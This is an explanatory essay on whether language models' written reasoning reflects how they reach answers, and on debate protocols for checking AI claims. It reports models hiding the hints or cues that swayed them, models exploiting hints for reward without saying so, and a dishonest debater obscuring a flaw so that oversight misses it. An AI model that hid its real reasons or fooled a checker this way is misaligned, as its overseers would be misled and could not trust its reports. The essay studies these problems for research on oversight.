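A newer kind of test changes the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines whether training a model to do better on one kind of test also improves its results on the other. It finds the two kinds "related but asymmetric", so success on one does not guarantee success on the other.

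### Sub-questions in one context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses these tests to compare three forms of prompted reasoning. The comparison covers one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first form, ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned without a set format. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in the same response, giving 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. In the third, a scaffold sent each sub-question to a new model call, and a final call used the sub-answers to answer the original question.

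| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, both bias tests | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| – user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| – every example has the answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

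A higher cutting score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. Writing sub-questions tripled the share of answers that a mistake changed, but separating the contexts raised it only a little further. In the other tests, the improvement came from separating the contexts.

Separate contexts probably help because the call that looks up when The Shins formed does not include the user's suggestion, so the suggestion cannot influence that answer. It can still influence the calls that write the sub-questions and give the final answer, which may be why accuracy fell by 9.2 points even with separate contexts. Later sub-questions also often copy earlier sub-answers word for word, which makes those answers harder to ignore.

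In a single context, the suggestion remains visible throughout. That explains why the shared form did worse than separate calls, but not why it did worse than an ordinary chain of thought, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't explain. One possible reason is that the model followed its sub-answers more closely than ordinary reasoning, as the test with mistakes shows, so a distortion the suggestion caused in a sub-answer was more likely to reach the final answer. The model lost only 16.6 points when it had worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so reasoning with the suggestion in view seems to have made it more likely to follow the suggestion.

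Even the best results leave a lot of room for unfaithful reasoning. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but with separate contexts only a third of the answers changed.

A model can also become less biased without reporting its influences more faithfully, because there may be less influence to report. In a further experiment, users stated an opinion about themselves or their views before asking a related question. The model disagreed with them 14.7% of the time when it answered sub-questions in separate calls and 4.7% of the time when it used a chain of thought. The researchers did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the sub-questions had probably just left out the user's opinion. Separate calls can also leave out useful information. Some sub-questions made no sense without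 the original question, which may have contributed to the 4.2-point loss of accuracy compared with a chain of thought.

### When the answer needs the steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that on many tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. Xin (*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, 2026) found the opposite on a task designed to make written steps necessary. In this task, four letters swap places between four boxes up to 24 times, and the model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin changed one of the written arrangements and checked whether the model's later steps and answer followed from the change.

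The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the replacement 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97 to 100% of the time. On problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, the rate still rose from about 40% in the smallest models to at least 97% in the largest, so the difference is probably not only due to small models losing track of the boxes.

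With four or more swaps, every model scored close to chance (one in 24) without written steps. With two swaps, the largest Qwen3 model was right 58% of the time without writing anything. Xin therefore expects models to rely less on short chains as they get better at answering without them. This also explains Lanham and colleagues' result, because a model that can already answer a question needs its steps less. When a question is easy for a model, its written steps are least reliable as a record of how it reached the answer.

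Other studies suggest that a model often settles on its answer early. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after its answer is fixed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal states. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning.

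### Is trained-in reasoning more faithful?

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so even long reasoning can omit what changed the answer. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. When that training led models to exploit hints to earn reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

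These rates are low, but the rates for prompted reasoning are lower. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three reasoning models with seven models without reasoning training. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so all the models wrote out their reasoning. The table shows how often the reasoning described the influence of a cue that had changed the answer.

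| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, which makes comparing them especially useful. V3 described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. Asking models without reasoning training to include all relevant factors did not help significantly, but fine-tuning a model to imitate R1's reasoning did. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned this way described the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did.

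In one example, a model is asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The right answer is Mississippian, but the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor chose Hohokam. A faithful response would state that Mississippian seems to fit best but defer to the professor, while an unfaithful one would claim that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds. A checker would correct the false statement about archaeology but miss why the model made it.

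Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

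The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Yanda Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also scored the same responses with a second classifier, which raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young says that the ranking of the models remained stable, but in the paper's own figures Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth.

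A checker who reads only the final answer will usually miss a hint's influence. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

On this evidence, trained-in reasoning discloses more than prompted reasoning. Xin did not find that it also makes the answer depend more on the steps. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters followed the edited steps at nearly the same rate with and without post-training. But Xin ran these tests with thinking mode off, so they don't show how much a long chain of thought determines the answer. A checker learns something when an influence appears in the reasoning, but if none appears, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

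### What happens when trainers reward the look of the steps?

An outcome reward scores the two responses about the temple mounds equally because they reach the same answer. A reward model that evaluates the whole response can score one higher, and developers have long used such models to train chatbots. Chua and Evans suspected that this training helps explain why models without reasoning training disclose so little.

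They sampled each reasoning model repeatedly to find pairs of responses with the same answer, only one of which described the cue's influence. GPT-4o then rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, it preferred the unfaithful response in 63% of pairs from the Gemini model and 71% of pairs from the Qwen model. A false justification may read more smoothly than a response that weighs an opinion against its own analysis, which can look confused. Some of the prompts also told the model not to be biased by the cue, which could lower the rating of an honest response. But GPT-4o still preferred unfaithful responses for the professor and black square cues, where the prompt contained no such instruction.

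Choosing the shorter response similarly favoured the unfaithful one in 69 to 82% of cases. The Kimi Team's limits on response length put this kind of pressure on a model, but nobody in these studies measured whether the limits made its reasoning less faithful. Chua and Evans's evidence is also indirect, because they used GPT-4o in place of the developers' own reward models and did not train a model on its ratings.

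A process reward model that scores steps accurately would give the false claim about the Hohokam a low score, but when the steps are correct, its scores wouldn't show whether those steps produced the answer.

### Following one disputed branch

A checker who can verify the whole argument doesn't need the written steps to reflect how the model reached its answer. If every step of a proof is valid, for example, the theorem holds however the model found it. But a large task may have far more steps than anyone can check.

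Recursive checking reduces a human judge's work by having two AI systems argue about the answer. One splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this form of AI debate in 2018. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the full tree ends in a million small claims, but the judge has to check only one.

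*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software, where one system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

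The method assumes that the reviewer can find the branch with the mistake. Irving and colleagues' original theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which makes this easy. Real systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose a debater claims that 91 is prime. To support this, the debater claims that 91 has no divisor from 2 to 4, none from 5 to 7, and none from 8 to 9. The reviewer disputes the middle claim because 7 times 13 is 91.

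The same argument can defeat an honest reviewer when the number is hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that it has a divisor. But no known method can find the divisor of a suitably chosen number in a reasonable time, and some internet encryption depends on this. The dishonest debater splits the possible divisors into ranges, and the reviewer cannot tell which range to dispute. A reviewer who chose at random among ten ranges at each of six levels would reach the false claim one time in a million.

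In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater turns an easy question into hard ones, without needing to know where the flaw in its own argument is. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments. It also affects iterated amplification, in which an expert combines a model's answers to sub-questions.

An earlier solution, from 2024, requires the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. An honest reviewer can then win efficiently, but the debaters can no longer expand only the disputed branch, which is the main advantage of recursive checking.

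### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer no longer has to find the mistake. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the debater who makes the argument Alice and the one who estimates the probabilities Bob:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into sub-claims.
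3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice earns points if these estimates bear out her prediction and loses points if they contradict it.
4. Alice picks the sub-claim to examine next, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. At the bottom, a human judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob can estimate that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he rates the main claim as certainly false and each sub-claim as 90% likely to be true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost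 nothing from hiding it.

Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If all ten sub-claims are true, Bob's estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but each of his sub-claim estimates is off by only ten points. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the dishonest one, so it has to reject both.

For this reason, an honest Alice needs an argument that is stable. Suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. A split is $\rho$-stable if

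$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\epsilon,$$

however the errors coincide. When every one of $q$ sub-claims must hold, $\rho$ equals $q$, which gives the same limit as adding up the steps' error rates. An argument that rests on a clear majority of the evidence is much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. If Bob wants to deny the conclusion, at least some of his estimates must be wrong by 25 points or more, and Alice can exploit that.

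Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins if she can answer every sub-question correctly and has a stable way to split the problem. They also prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's gains, even if her argument is unstable. The need for stability therefore restricts which true claims Alice can defend, but the protection against false claims doesn't depend on it.

That protection applies on average over many questions, not to each one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has chosen. The researchers describe Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$. For ten sub-claims ($q = 10$), that factor is about a billion, so the theorem is practical only for splits into a few parts. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error, which the researchers corrected in July 2026 by changing the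 definition of stability.

### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob checks how easily errors in those answers could reverse the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on it, until a single claim is left for the judge.

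Bob doesn't choose every sub-claim with equal probability. Each sub-claim $i$ gets a weight $t_i$, and every set of sub-answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

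Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong sub-answers would change it, so those sub-answers form one of the sets $B$ and their weights sum to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least $1/\rho$, without knowing which ones are wrong. Over $d$ levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

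Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, so checking one of them at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer would reverse the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and Bob objects.

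With a sensitivity of at most 4 at each of three levels, one debate in 64 exposes a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose it with 95% probability, and each time the judge would rule on only one of the 970,299 small claims in the full tree.

The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. To get these results, Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the composition rule in advance, that people can easily verify that each split is valid, that an honest Alice can answer every sub-question, and that the judge is right about the final claim. Neither protocol corrects mistakes that human judges consistently make, and both papers are theoretical, with no tests on language models.

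Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions, because any reliable checker needs a number of questions proportional to $\rho^d$. When every step of an argument must hold, as in multi-hop questions, long sums and the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, the sensitivity equals the number of steps, so checking a sample saves almost no work. If one move in a million is wrong, a judge who inspects a random move will almost certainly miss it.

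Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Neither category covers answers that depend on a long chain of ordinary facts, such as the date of a king's death. Lean cannot check these facts, and one error is enough to make the answer wrong.
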